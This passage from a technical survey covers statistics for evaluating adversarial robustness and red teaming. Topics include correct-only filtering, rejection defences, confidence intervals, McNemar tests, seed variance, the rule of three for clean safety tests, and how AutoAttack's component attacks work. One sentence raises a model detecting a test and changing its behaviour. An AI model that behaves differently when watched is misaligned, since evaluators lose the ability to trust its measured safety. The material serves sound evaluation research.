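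Models can also be compared using only the images that all of them classify correctly. Each model then has a clean accuracy of 100% on the set, so its robust accuracy is 1 − ASR, and both measures give the same ranking of models. Studies of transfer often use this filter. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) used 100 ImageNet images that all five of its networks classified correctly, because transfer between two models means less if they cannot classify the original image.

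The drawback is that the remaining images are easier than average. Ozbulak and colleagues, whose common filter kept 38% of the ImageNet validation images, described their study as a "best-case analysis". In the small example, model A still classifies four of the five images in the common set correctly under attack, but only four of the eight it originally classified correctly. Multiplying its clean accuracy on all ten images by its accuracy under attack on the common set would give 80% × 80% = 64%, well above its actual robust accuracy of 40%.

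The results also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Adding a third model that classifies only images 1 to 3 correctly shrinks the common set to those three images, and the ASR of both A and B falls to 0%. On CIFAR-10, a comparison that included the five-layer network from RobustBench could keep at most 44.73% of the test images, however accurate the other models were.

Without a filter, the success rate of an untargeted attack is 1 − R, as long as the attack does not correct any mistakes. This rate ranks models in the same order as robust accuracy and uses the same images for each model, but it is a poor measure of what the attack achieved because it counts images that the model already misclassified. In the example, these make up two of the six successes against model A and five of the seven against model B.

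Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use an unfiltered success rate to benchmark transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 images on an undefended ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks. One basic multi-step attack had a success rate of 17.7% against Inception-v3, which is undefended, and 39.7% against an adversarially trained network, so the defended network looked more than twice as vulnerable. A much stronger attack raised the rate to 81.9% for Inception-v3 but only to 49.7% for the defended network.

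The most likely explanation is that the adversarially trained network had misclassified more than a third of the images before any attack. If its clean error was 39%, for example, the basic attack made the network misclassify only about 1% of the images it had classified correctly. Listing each model's clean error beside the success rates would show readers how much of each rate the attack caused.

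Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing three counts for each model: the number of inputs tested (N), the number classified correctly before the attack (M) and the number of those that the model misclassified under attack (S). Readers can then calculate clean accuracy, robust accuracy and both the filtered and unfiltered ASR. Filtering to the inputs that every model classifies correctly also requires the results for each input, because the counts do not show which inputs those are. Evaluators of language models also have to decide whether to filter, because these models sometimes comply with a harmful request without any attack.

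### Defences that can reject an input

If a defence can reject inputs, a correct-only filter should keep only the inputs that the whole defence accepts and classifies correctly before the attack. Filtering on the classifier's output alone also keeps inputs that the defence already rejects. Attacks on these inputs usually fail because the defence rejects the attacked versions too, so rejecting more unattacked inputs can lower the ASR.

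Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 unaltered inputs. The evaluators add a detector, which rejects 70 of these 900 and 50 of the 100 that the classifier gets wrong. The full defence then gives 830 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and rejects 120 inputs. When the evaluators attack the 830, the defence accepts and misclassifies 249, rejects 166 and still classifies 415 correctly. The table shows three success rates they could report, assuming that the 70 rejected inputs stay rejected under attack.

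| Inputs counted | What counts as a success | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 830 accepted and correct | a wrong answer | 249/830 = 30.0% |
| 830 accepted and correct | a wrong answer or a rejection | 415/830 = 50.0% |
| 900 that the classifier alone gets right | a wrong answer | 249/900 = 27.7% |

The first rate is appropriate when the attacker needs a wrong answer, such as to get a prohibited image past a filter. The second is appropriate when the attacker gains from any disruption, such as making a system stop working on legitimate inputs. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) uses the stricter standard in its worst-case measure, which counts an input as robust only if the defence accepts it and classifies it correctly under every possible attack. The third rate is misleading because wrongly rejecting 70 ordinary inputs makes the defence look stronger.

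None of these rates measures how many clean inputs the defence rejects, so evaluators have to report that separately. A defence that rejects everything allows no successful attacks under the first definition, but it is useless. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) reports the accuracy on accepted clean inputs, the share of clean inputs rejected, and a measure of robust accuracy that accounts for detection. In the example, the first two figures are 830/880 = 94.3% and 12%. The accuracy on accepted inputs is higher than the classifier's original 90%, but the number of correct answers falls from 900 to 830.

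Most detectors have an adjustable threshold, and a stricter one rejects more attacks and more ordinary inputs. To compare defences fairly, evaluators can set each threshold to give the same number of false alarms. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three detectors at a false positive rate of 5%. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* instead limits the number of correctly classified clean inputs each defence can reject to 10% of all clean inputs. On a test set of 10,000, each defence can therefore reject at most 1,000 such inputs, whatever its clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues recommend showing the full range of thresholds with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms. They add that in some applications a defence may reject adversarial examples but must still classify inputs that are merely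 noisy.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that the original evaluation of one of the three detectors used an attack that targeted only the classifier. The defence's robust accuracy, reported as 99%, fell below 12% when they used an attack designed to fool the classifier and avoid detection at the same time.

The acceptable number of rejected clean inputs depends on how bad a rejection is compared with a wrong answer. For two-class problems, *ATRO* (2020), which trains classifiers with an option to reject, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and a smaller penalty c, between 0 and 1/2, for each rejection. If c were 1/2 or more, there would be no reason to reject, since a random guess is wrong only half the time. On the clean inputs in the example, the classifier without the detector has a total penalty of 100. With the detector, the total is 50 + 0.1 × 120 = 62 if c is 0.1, but 104 if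 c is 0.45. At the higher value, the detector makes the system slightly worse on clean inputs, so only its effect on attacks could justify using it.

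## How many inputs are enough

Suppose a network still classifies 600 of 1,000 test images correctly after an attack. Its robust accuracy on those images is 60%, but another 1,000 images from the same source would probably give a slightly different figure. The size of the difference depends mainly on the number of images.

### The standard error of a proportion

Score an image 1 if the network still gets it right after the attack and 0 if it does not, and let p be the long-run share of 1s. A single score then has mean p and variance

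$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

If the n images are independent draws, their variances add up, so the number of correct answers has variance np(1−p). Dividing the count by n to get a proportion divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a measured proportion within 1.96 standard errors of the true proportion, p. Evaluators do not know p, so they use the measured proportion to estimate the standard error. For a given sample size, the margin of error is widest when the proportion is 50%.

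| Number of images | 95% margin at 50% | 95% margin at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±0.8 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.6 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many images. For an attack success rate, the sample size n is the number of attacked inputs. If a filter keeps only the 450 of 1,000 images that the model classifies correctly, the margin of error is based on n = 450.

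### Small samples and rates near 0% or 100%

The simple margin fails when there are only a few successes or failures. If an attack succeeds on 2 of 100 images, the margin gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, but a success rate cannot be negative. If the attack never succeeds, the margin is zero, even though 100 images are too few to determine the success rate exactly.

The Wilson interval avoids this by working out the standard error separately for each candidate value of p and keeping the values that fit the observed proportion p̂. With z = 1.96, its limits are

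$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 2 successes in 100, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is 0.6% to 7.0%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, is 0.2% to 7.0%. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, usually more, so it tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval contains the true rate close to 95% of the time on average, but can fall somewhat short for particular rates.

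Wilson is therefore a sensible default for a table of success rates. Clopper–Pearson is better when someone will rely on the limit, such as in a claim that a defence fails on fewer than 1% of inputs. For 600 correct answers out of 1,000, the choice hardly matters, because all three methods agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), a paper on attacking language models, reports Wilson intervals for its success rates. The intervals extend at most 4.3 percentage points either way for 520 harmful requests and at most 6.9 for 200. The paper states that they cover uncertainty from the choice of requests, with the attack text and the judge held fixed.

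### These images and images like them

When evaluators attack all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the robust accuracy on those images has no sampling error. The one-point margin applies only to claims about new images from the same source.

A random sample of the test set falls in between. For a claim about the full set of N images, the standard error shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

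When 5,000 of the 10,000 test images are used and the measured rate is 50%, the margin of error is 1.0 point for the full test set and 1.4 points for similar images outside it. A ranking on a fixed test set needs only the first estimate. Most papers on defences need the second, because they recommend a method for use on other images.

Neither margin accounts for a change in the kind of image. CIFAR-10.1 has roughly 2,000 new images, which gives a margin of about 1.3 points at 90% accuracy, but ordinary classifiers lost 4 to 10 points on them.

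Certified accuracy has the same sampling error, because the proofs cover only the images tested. If a verifier certifies 450 of 1,000 images, the share it could certify among similar images is 45%, give or take 3.1 points.

### Comparing two models on the same images

The first and second networks on the 2021 RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 had robust accuracies of 66.56% and 65.87%. The second came from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* by Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020). The gap is 0.69 points, or 69 images out of 10,000. If the evaluators had tested each network on its own random sample of 10,000, the standard error of the gap would be

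$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6656 \times 0.3344}{10000} + \frac{0.6587 \times 0.3413}{10000}} \approx 0.0067$$

or 0.67 points. The gap is only about one standard error, which could easily be chance.

But both networks faced the same images, and many images are easy for both or hard for both. McNemar's test (1947) therefore compares b, the number of images that only the first network gets right under attack, with c, the number that only the second gets right. The remaining images do not show which network is better, so *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, treats b + c rather than n as the effective sample size.

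If the networks are equally robust, each image on which they disagree is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The difference b − c then has a standard deviation of √(b + c), and the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A z value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Many papers report z squared, called chi-squared, which has a cut-off of 3.84. If the models disagree on only a couple of dozen inputs, evaluators should compute the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

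For the top two networks, b − c is 69, but the leaderboard does not give b + c. If, for example, they disagreed on 1,001 images, with 535 in favour of the first network and 466 in favour of the second, z would be 69/√1001 ≈ 2.2, and the gap would be significant. With 2,000 disagreements, z would be about 1.5. The gap is significant if the networks disagree on fewer than about 1,240 images.

If the two networks' errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 4,470 images, and z would fall to 1.03, the same as in the calculation with separate samples. Treating the results as independent therefore ignores any overlap between the two networks' errors. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recounts that in 1998 Dietterich recommended McNemar's test over a comparison of two separate proportions. Evaluators need to keep the result for every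 image to run the test, and to publish b and c so that readers can check it.

### How many inputs a comparison needs

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level. For two models tested on separate samples, each with an accuracy near p, the number of images needed per model to detect a difference δ is about

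$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

At an accuracy of 60%, detecting one point takes about 38,000 images per model, almost four times the CIFAR-10 test set.

For models tested on the same images, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on monitoring models in use, gives a formula that Connor published in 1987. With ψ for the share of images on which the models disagree, the two-sided version is

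$$n \ge \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.84\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the models disagree on 10% of the images, detecting one point takes about 7,800 images. The table gives rounded results for other cases.

| True difference | Separate samples, 60% accuracy | Same images, 5% disagreement | Same images, 10% disagreement | Same images, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 38,000 per model | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
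| 2 points | 9,400 per model | 980 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 1,500 per model | 160 | 310 | 630 |

If two defences disagree on 10% of images, a difference of about 0.9 percentage points is detectable with 80% power on the full CIFAR-10 test set, and about 1.3 points on the 5,000 ImageNet photographs on RobustBench. With 1,000 images, the detectable difference is 2.8 points. Smaller differences may still be statistically significant, but the significance test will miss them more often.

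A test with too little power also exaggerates the differences it finds. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of experiments on language processing, gives an example in which two models truly differ by about two points and disagree on 10% of examples. The power is only about 25% with 500 examples and nearly 80% with 2,000. With 500 examples, a difference has to reach about 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference by at least 40%.

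Small test sets are common in research on language-model agents because each trial is expensive. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents act only with proper authorisation, has 45 paired scenarios. According to its power analysis, the smallest detectable effect is 18.5 points if two conditions produce different outcomes in 10 scenarios, and 42.4 points if they differ in all 45. *Capable but Careless* (2026), on agents that leak private information, reports that its main study of 117 cases can detect a difference of 11.7 points. Such studies can detect large effects but would probably miss a five-point reduction in leaks.

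### Many comparisons on a leaderboard

The 98 defended models in Bunzel's analysis of the main CIFAR-10 benchmark form 4,753 pairs. If all 98 were equally robust, testing every pair at the 5% significance level would still flag about 238 pairs as different.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten models that screen prompts for harmful content. Ten models form 45 pairs, so Young lowered the significance level for McNemar's test from 0.05 to 0.0011. The best model, which was 85.3% accurate on 1,445 prompts, still differed significantly from all the others, including the runner-up at 82.8%.

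The gap at the top of the 2021 leaderboard would not be significant after a similar correction. The assumed z of 2.2 would be enough for a single comparison planned in advance, but with 97 comparisons between neighbours on a 98-model leaderboard, z would need to reach about 3.5. The Bonferroni correction is strict and misses some real differences, but without any correction, small gaps between neighbours are weak evidence that one model is better. The top score is also probably slightly higher than the model would get on new images, because good luck with the test set helps a model reach first place.

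### Training seeds

Training involves random choices, such as the network's starting parameters and the order of the images. A number called the seed determines these choices, so training with a different seed produces a different network. McNemar's test compares two trained networks, so it does not show which training method is better when each method has produced only one network.

Gowal and colleagues trained the same baseline network ten times on CIFAR-10 alone and ten times with extra images. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) repeated ordinary adversarial training and its own variant five times each. Two 2025 papers used three seeds: *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, on low-compute training with one-step attacks, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, on attacks that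 change only a few pixels.

| Training repeated | Runs | Spread of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, CIFAR-10 only (Gowal and colleagues) | 10 | ±0.23 points |
| Baseline, additional pictures (Gowal and colleagues) | 10 | ±0.25 |
| Two methods on a ResNet-18 (*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*) | 5 each | ±0.18 and ±0.13 |
| One-step training, where it did not collapse (*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*) | 3 each | ±0.4 to ±0.9 |
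| Training against sparse attacks (*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*) | 3 each | ±0.2 to ±0.7 |

With a spread of 0.25 points for each network, the difference between two separately trained networks has a spread of about 0.25 × √2 ≈ 0.35 points. The 0.69-point gap at the top of the 2021 leaderboard is about twice that, but the comparison is rough because both of those networks are much larger than the baseline.

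Averaging k runs gives a result whose standard deviation is that of a single run divided by √k. But three runs give a poor estimate of the single-run standard deviation. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true value extends from about half the measured value to six times it.

Developers can also raise their reported robust accuracy slightly by training several networks and publishing the best. Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for every setting and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on separate validation images. Even a perfect choice between two runs would add only about 0.14 points on average if the standard deviation between runs is 0.25 points.

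Using more test images removes some of the variation between seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with the same settings. Accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. When Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of the runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

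The networks trained from lucky seeds had mostly happened to get certain borderline images right, and they were hardly better on other images. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy between networks would be about 20 times smaller on an unlimited supply of similar images, a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. This held for ordinary accuracy when training was stable and complete, but not when training was unstable or the test images differed in kind from the training images.

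Seeds can matter far more for certified accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST until each reached 99.4% accuracy, and ran a verifier on the first 100 test digits. With an L∞ budget of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Sampling 100 digits gives a standard error of only about 5 points, which is too small to explain the spread.

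Networks that did well on the first 50 digits also did well on the next 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966 at every budget tested. For detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

Developers might reply that they can use the best of the ten networks because a certificate applies to only one network. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test set. Developers could avoid this by choosing the network on separate validation images, and the MNIST results suggest that its advantage would often last. The chosen network's result would still be little evidence about the training method.

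The 28.9-point spread is probably far from typical, though. Le and Cao trained their networks without any method for making them robust or easy to certify. They also chose budgets at which certified accuracy falls steeply, from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a small difference in robustness changes whether many digits can be certified. They compare the spread with gains of 2 to 10 points in papers on improving certified robustness, but networks trained for certification may vary much less.

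A single seed can reverse the ranking of two language-model defences. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, which are meant to stop people from retraining a public model for harmful uses. In one test, RepNoise had the better harm score with the first seed, 15.7 against 27.5 (lower is better). With the next two seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed below 25. The standard deviation was 14.8 for RepNoise and 1.7 for BECON.

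### Attack seeds

Attacks also involve random choices, such as the starting point of the search. Robust accuracy hardly varied for the ResNet-18 that Croce and colleagues attacked with four seeds, or for three networks from other leaderboards. The standard deviation for each network was between 0.000 and 0.018 points, and 0.018 points is about two images in 10,000. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) reports a similar standard deviation, about 0.01 points, for repeated runs of its attack on four CIFAR-10 defences.

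A single run of such an attack is therefore enough to measure average robust accuracy, but some other attacks need several. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) trains a separate network to generate the changes, then uses them against models it has no access to. Across five seeds, the attacked models' accuracy had standard deviations from about 0.2 to 2.0 points, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack. Evaluators using this kind of attack should train it several times and report the spread. If the defence or a language model's answers involve randomness, results can also vary on the same input, so each input should be tested repeatedly.

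### When no attack succeeds

Safety tests of language models sometimes end without a single harmful answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at that level:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When n trials produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and it works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The limit is about 3% for 100 trials and 0.3% for 1,000. A two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval has a higher upper limit, about 3.7/n.

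Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what such a clean result can show. If 1% of prompts produce harm, the chance that 299 prompts produce none is just under 5%, so 299 clean results exclude a harm rate of 1% at the 5% level. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to exclude that rate. But if only 0.1% of prompts produce harm, there is a 59% chance that 520 prompts produce none.

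Kaur also asks how far a clean result should change someone's belief. The comparison is between a higher harm rate p and half that rate, as when a developer says that a new model has halved the risk. A clean run multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

With 520 prompts, Λ₀ is 0.77 when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Someone who started at even odds would lower the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%. When comparing 1% and 0.5%, Λ₀ is 0.073, and that probability falls to about 7%. The table gives the number of clean prompts needed for each standard of evidence.

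| Harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts all pass | Clean prompts to exclude this rate at the 5% level | Clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A single harmful answer can be evidence for a lower or a higher harm rate, depending on which rates are compared. Among 520 prompts, a harm rate of 1% would produce about five harmful answers and a rate of 0.5% about three, so seeing just one supports the lower rate. If the rates compared are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54.

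Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are informative about common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones, and for those recommends tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones rather than longer lists of prompts. Suppose an expert red-teaming campaign, a deliberate search for failures, would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign would then provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. These success rates are illustrative, and measuring the real ones would require models already known to be unsafe or safe.

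Comparing two models' harm rates also takes far more prompts than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a two-sided test needs 4,670 prompts per model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, whereas 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to exclude a rate of 1% for a single model.

### Independent trials

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent. If inputs come in groups that tend to succeed or fail together, the sample contains less information than its size suggests. With an average of m inputs per group and a correlation ρ within groups, the effective sample size is approximately

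$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For example, 1,000 consecutive digits from the clean half of the MNIST test set form about ten groups, one for each writer, so m is about 100. If the correlation within groups is 0.01, the digits contain about as much information as 500 independent ones. Near-duplicate prompts also reduce the effective sample size in tests of language models. Grouping makes a run with no harmful results more likely at any given harm rate, so the rule of three gives an upper limit that is too low.

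Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent either. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. If the prompts are treated as independent, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. The evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, but using all 1,640 responses as the sample size would make the interval too narrow, and the card does not report how many of them were harmful.

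Adaptive testing also breaks the assumption that trials are independent. A tester who writes a hundred prompts, each based on earlier answers, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. An independent repeat has to start over with another tester or seed. The assumption fails more thoroughly when a model detects the test and changes its behaviour, because all its answers then depend on that detection. Even fully independent trials put a bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those tested, and an attacker will look for others.

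### How often papers report uncertainty

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness from 2019 to 2026 and found no confidence intervals. The survey is small and covers only one branch of the field. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the nine gave the information about grouping needed to interpret the result.

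Intervals would often be easy to add, since anyone with the two counts can calculate one. *Logit-Gap Steering* reproduces a checklist on which authors answer whether their paper reports suitable error bars, with instructions to state which sources of variation the bars capture. Without that statement, "±0.3" could describe variation across images, training seeds or attack seeds.

Testing more prompts makes attack success rates more precise, but it does not make them comparable. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions from AI red teaming rest on comparing rates that measure different things, or that measure the intended thing poorly. For example, two teams' rates measure different things if one team counts any harmful answer as a success and the other counts only detailed instructions.

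## Counting successes across several attacks

Suppose evaluators test two attacks on a classifier, using ten images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Attack X fools it on images 1 to 4, and attack Y on images 4 to 7. Each attack has a success rate of 40%, so their average is also 40%. But an attacker who can use both succeeds on images 1 to 7, or 70%. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore 30% against this attacker, compared with 60% against either attack alone.

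### The per-example worst case

The 70% figure is the per-example worst case, which counts an input as broken if any attack in the set breaks it. Let sₐ(xᵢ) be 1 if the model still classifies input xᵢ correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. Robust accuracy against a set of attacks 𝒜 is then the mean over inputs of the minimum over attacks:

$$R_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s_a(x_i)$$

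The order of the two operations matters. Taking the mean for each attack and then the minimum across attacks gives the result of the strongest single attack, which is 60% in the example. That figure is never lower than the per-example worst case, and the average over attacks is never lower than either.

The success rates of the separate attacks do not determine the combined rate. If two attacks each succeed on four of ten images, they could break the same four images or eight different ones, so the combined rate could be anything from 40% to 80%. Evaluators therefore have to keep the result of every attack on every image.

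Averaging also makes a defence look better when evaluators add a useless attack. If attack Z never succeeds, including it lowers the average success rate in the example from 40% to about 27%, while the worst-case rate stays at 70%. Under the worst-case rule, adding an attack can never raise the measured robust accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-example rule partly because it prevents inconclusive comparisons, in which defence A does better against attack X and defence B does better against attack Y. The attacks must all belong to a single threat model, so combining L∞ and L2 attacks makes sense only if the attacker may use either.

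Averages are appropriate when there is no attacker. RobustBench also has leaderboards for common corruptions such as blur, for which Croce and colleagues average accuracy over all corruption types and severities.

### DEEPSEC

In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences. It includes 16 attacks and 13 defences. The accompanying paper ranked the defences by their average result over the attacks.

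Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, objected that this average describes no real attacker. A robustness of 60% on the platform means that an attacker who picks a distance at random (50% L∞, 45% L2, 5% L0), and then picks one of the platform's attacks for that distance at random, fails 60% of the time. NAT, a simple form of adversarial training, had the highest average on CIFAR-10, although earlier attacks had already shown that it was less accurate than the method of Mądry and colleagues under every distance.

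The platform also calculated success rates from different numbers of examples, because it tested defences only on adversarial examples that had already fooled an undefended network. Against one defence, a one-step attack called LLC succeeded on 39% of 134 examples, while its multi-step version, ILLC, succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000. ILLC therefore broke 163 images and LLC only about 52, even though LLC's success rate was more than twice as high.

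Some of the attacks were faulty. On MNIST, the platform's fast gradient sign method succeeded on 30.4% of images, whereas Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. When Carlini ran the platform's version 16 times, its success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, enough to make many of the published differences statistically insignificant.

Because the examples came from an undefended network, Carlini concluded that the results were useful only as a study of transfer. Reporting the per-example worst case would not have fixed this, since all the attacks were too weak.

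### AutoAttack

The worst case is only as informative as the attacks in the set, and evaluators who choose and tune their own attacks can easily leave out the one that matters. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to provide a fixed set that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in order:

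1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss.** This version of projected gradient descent adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress after 22 of its 100 steps, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.
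2. **Auto-PGD with a targeted loss.** It makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at one of the nine wrong classes that the model scored highest on the original image.
3. **FAB.** This attack also aims at nine classes, but it looks for the smallest change that produces an error instead of using the whole budget.
4. **Square Attack.** It uses no gradients. It tries random changes, for up to 5,000 queries, and sees only the model's scores.

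Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the first attack leaves 4,475 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified. The other three attacks break 71 of those, which gives a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Skipping broken images saves time without changing the count, because an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it.

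The second attack uses a different loss because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident model. A network gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves all the model's answers the same, but it can push the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein therefore divide by a difference between logits. In the untargeted form, with z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest logits, the loss is

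$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the three largest logits are 10, 8 and 4, and the first belongs to the correct class, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 4) = −1/3. Multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change it. On one CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with the targeted version of the new loss.

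The next table shows the robust accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack. The networks come from Mądry and colleagues, Wang and Zhang (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020). The budget is 0.031 for the network of Xiao and colleagues and 8/255 for the others.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square | Average of the four | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
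|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 46.7% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 48.8% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 43.0% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 31.3% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

Wang and Zhang's network is more robust than that of Mądry and colleagues on average across the attacks, but 17 points less robust in the worst case.

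Most of the benefit of combining attacks comes from including at least one that works on the defence being tested. Across the 46 networks for which Croce and Hein list these results side by side, accuracy under the combined attacks was never more than 2.2 points below accuracy under the best single attack. But the best attack varied between networks, and cross-entropy Auto-PGD left one network's accuracy 89 points above the combined result. The targeted version was the most reliable, leaving accuracy at most 14 points above the combined result.

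Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for eight. Some of the original figures came from part of the test set, so small differences may be due to sampling. For the remaining network, the developers' own result was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. They used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image, compared with at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries for AutoAttack.

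Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and RobustBench treats it that way. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model and require a public paper and a copy of the trained network. They list entries without a copy as unverified and may later remove them. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the best known robust accuracy, so the worst case in effect includes attacks by other researchers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to assemble the set of attacks, with AutoAttack's attacks as building blocks.

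### Restarts and target classes

The same counting rule applies to several runs of one attack. Gradient-based attacks move step by step towards a higher loss and can get stuck at a point where no small step increases it. Evaluators therefore restart the attack from other random points within the budget and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starting points have worked well in earlier studies. If the model is deterministic, an adversarial example from the thirtieth run is as valid as one from the first, since it will fool the model every time. Models whose outputs vary randomly need different treatment.

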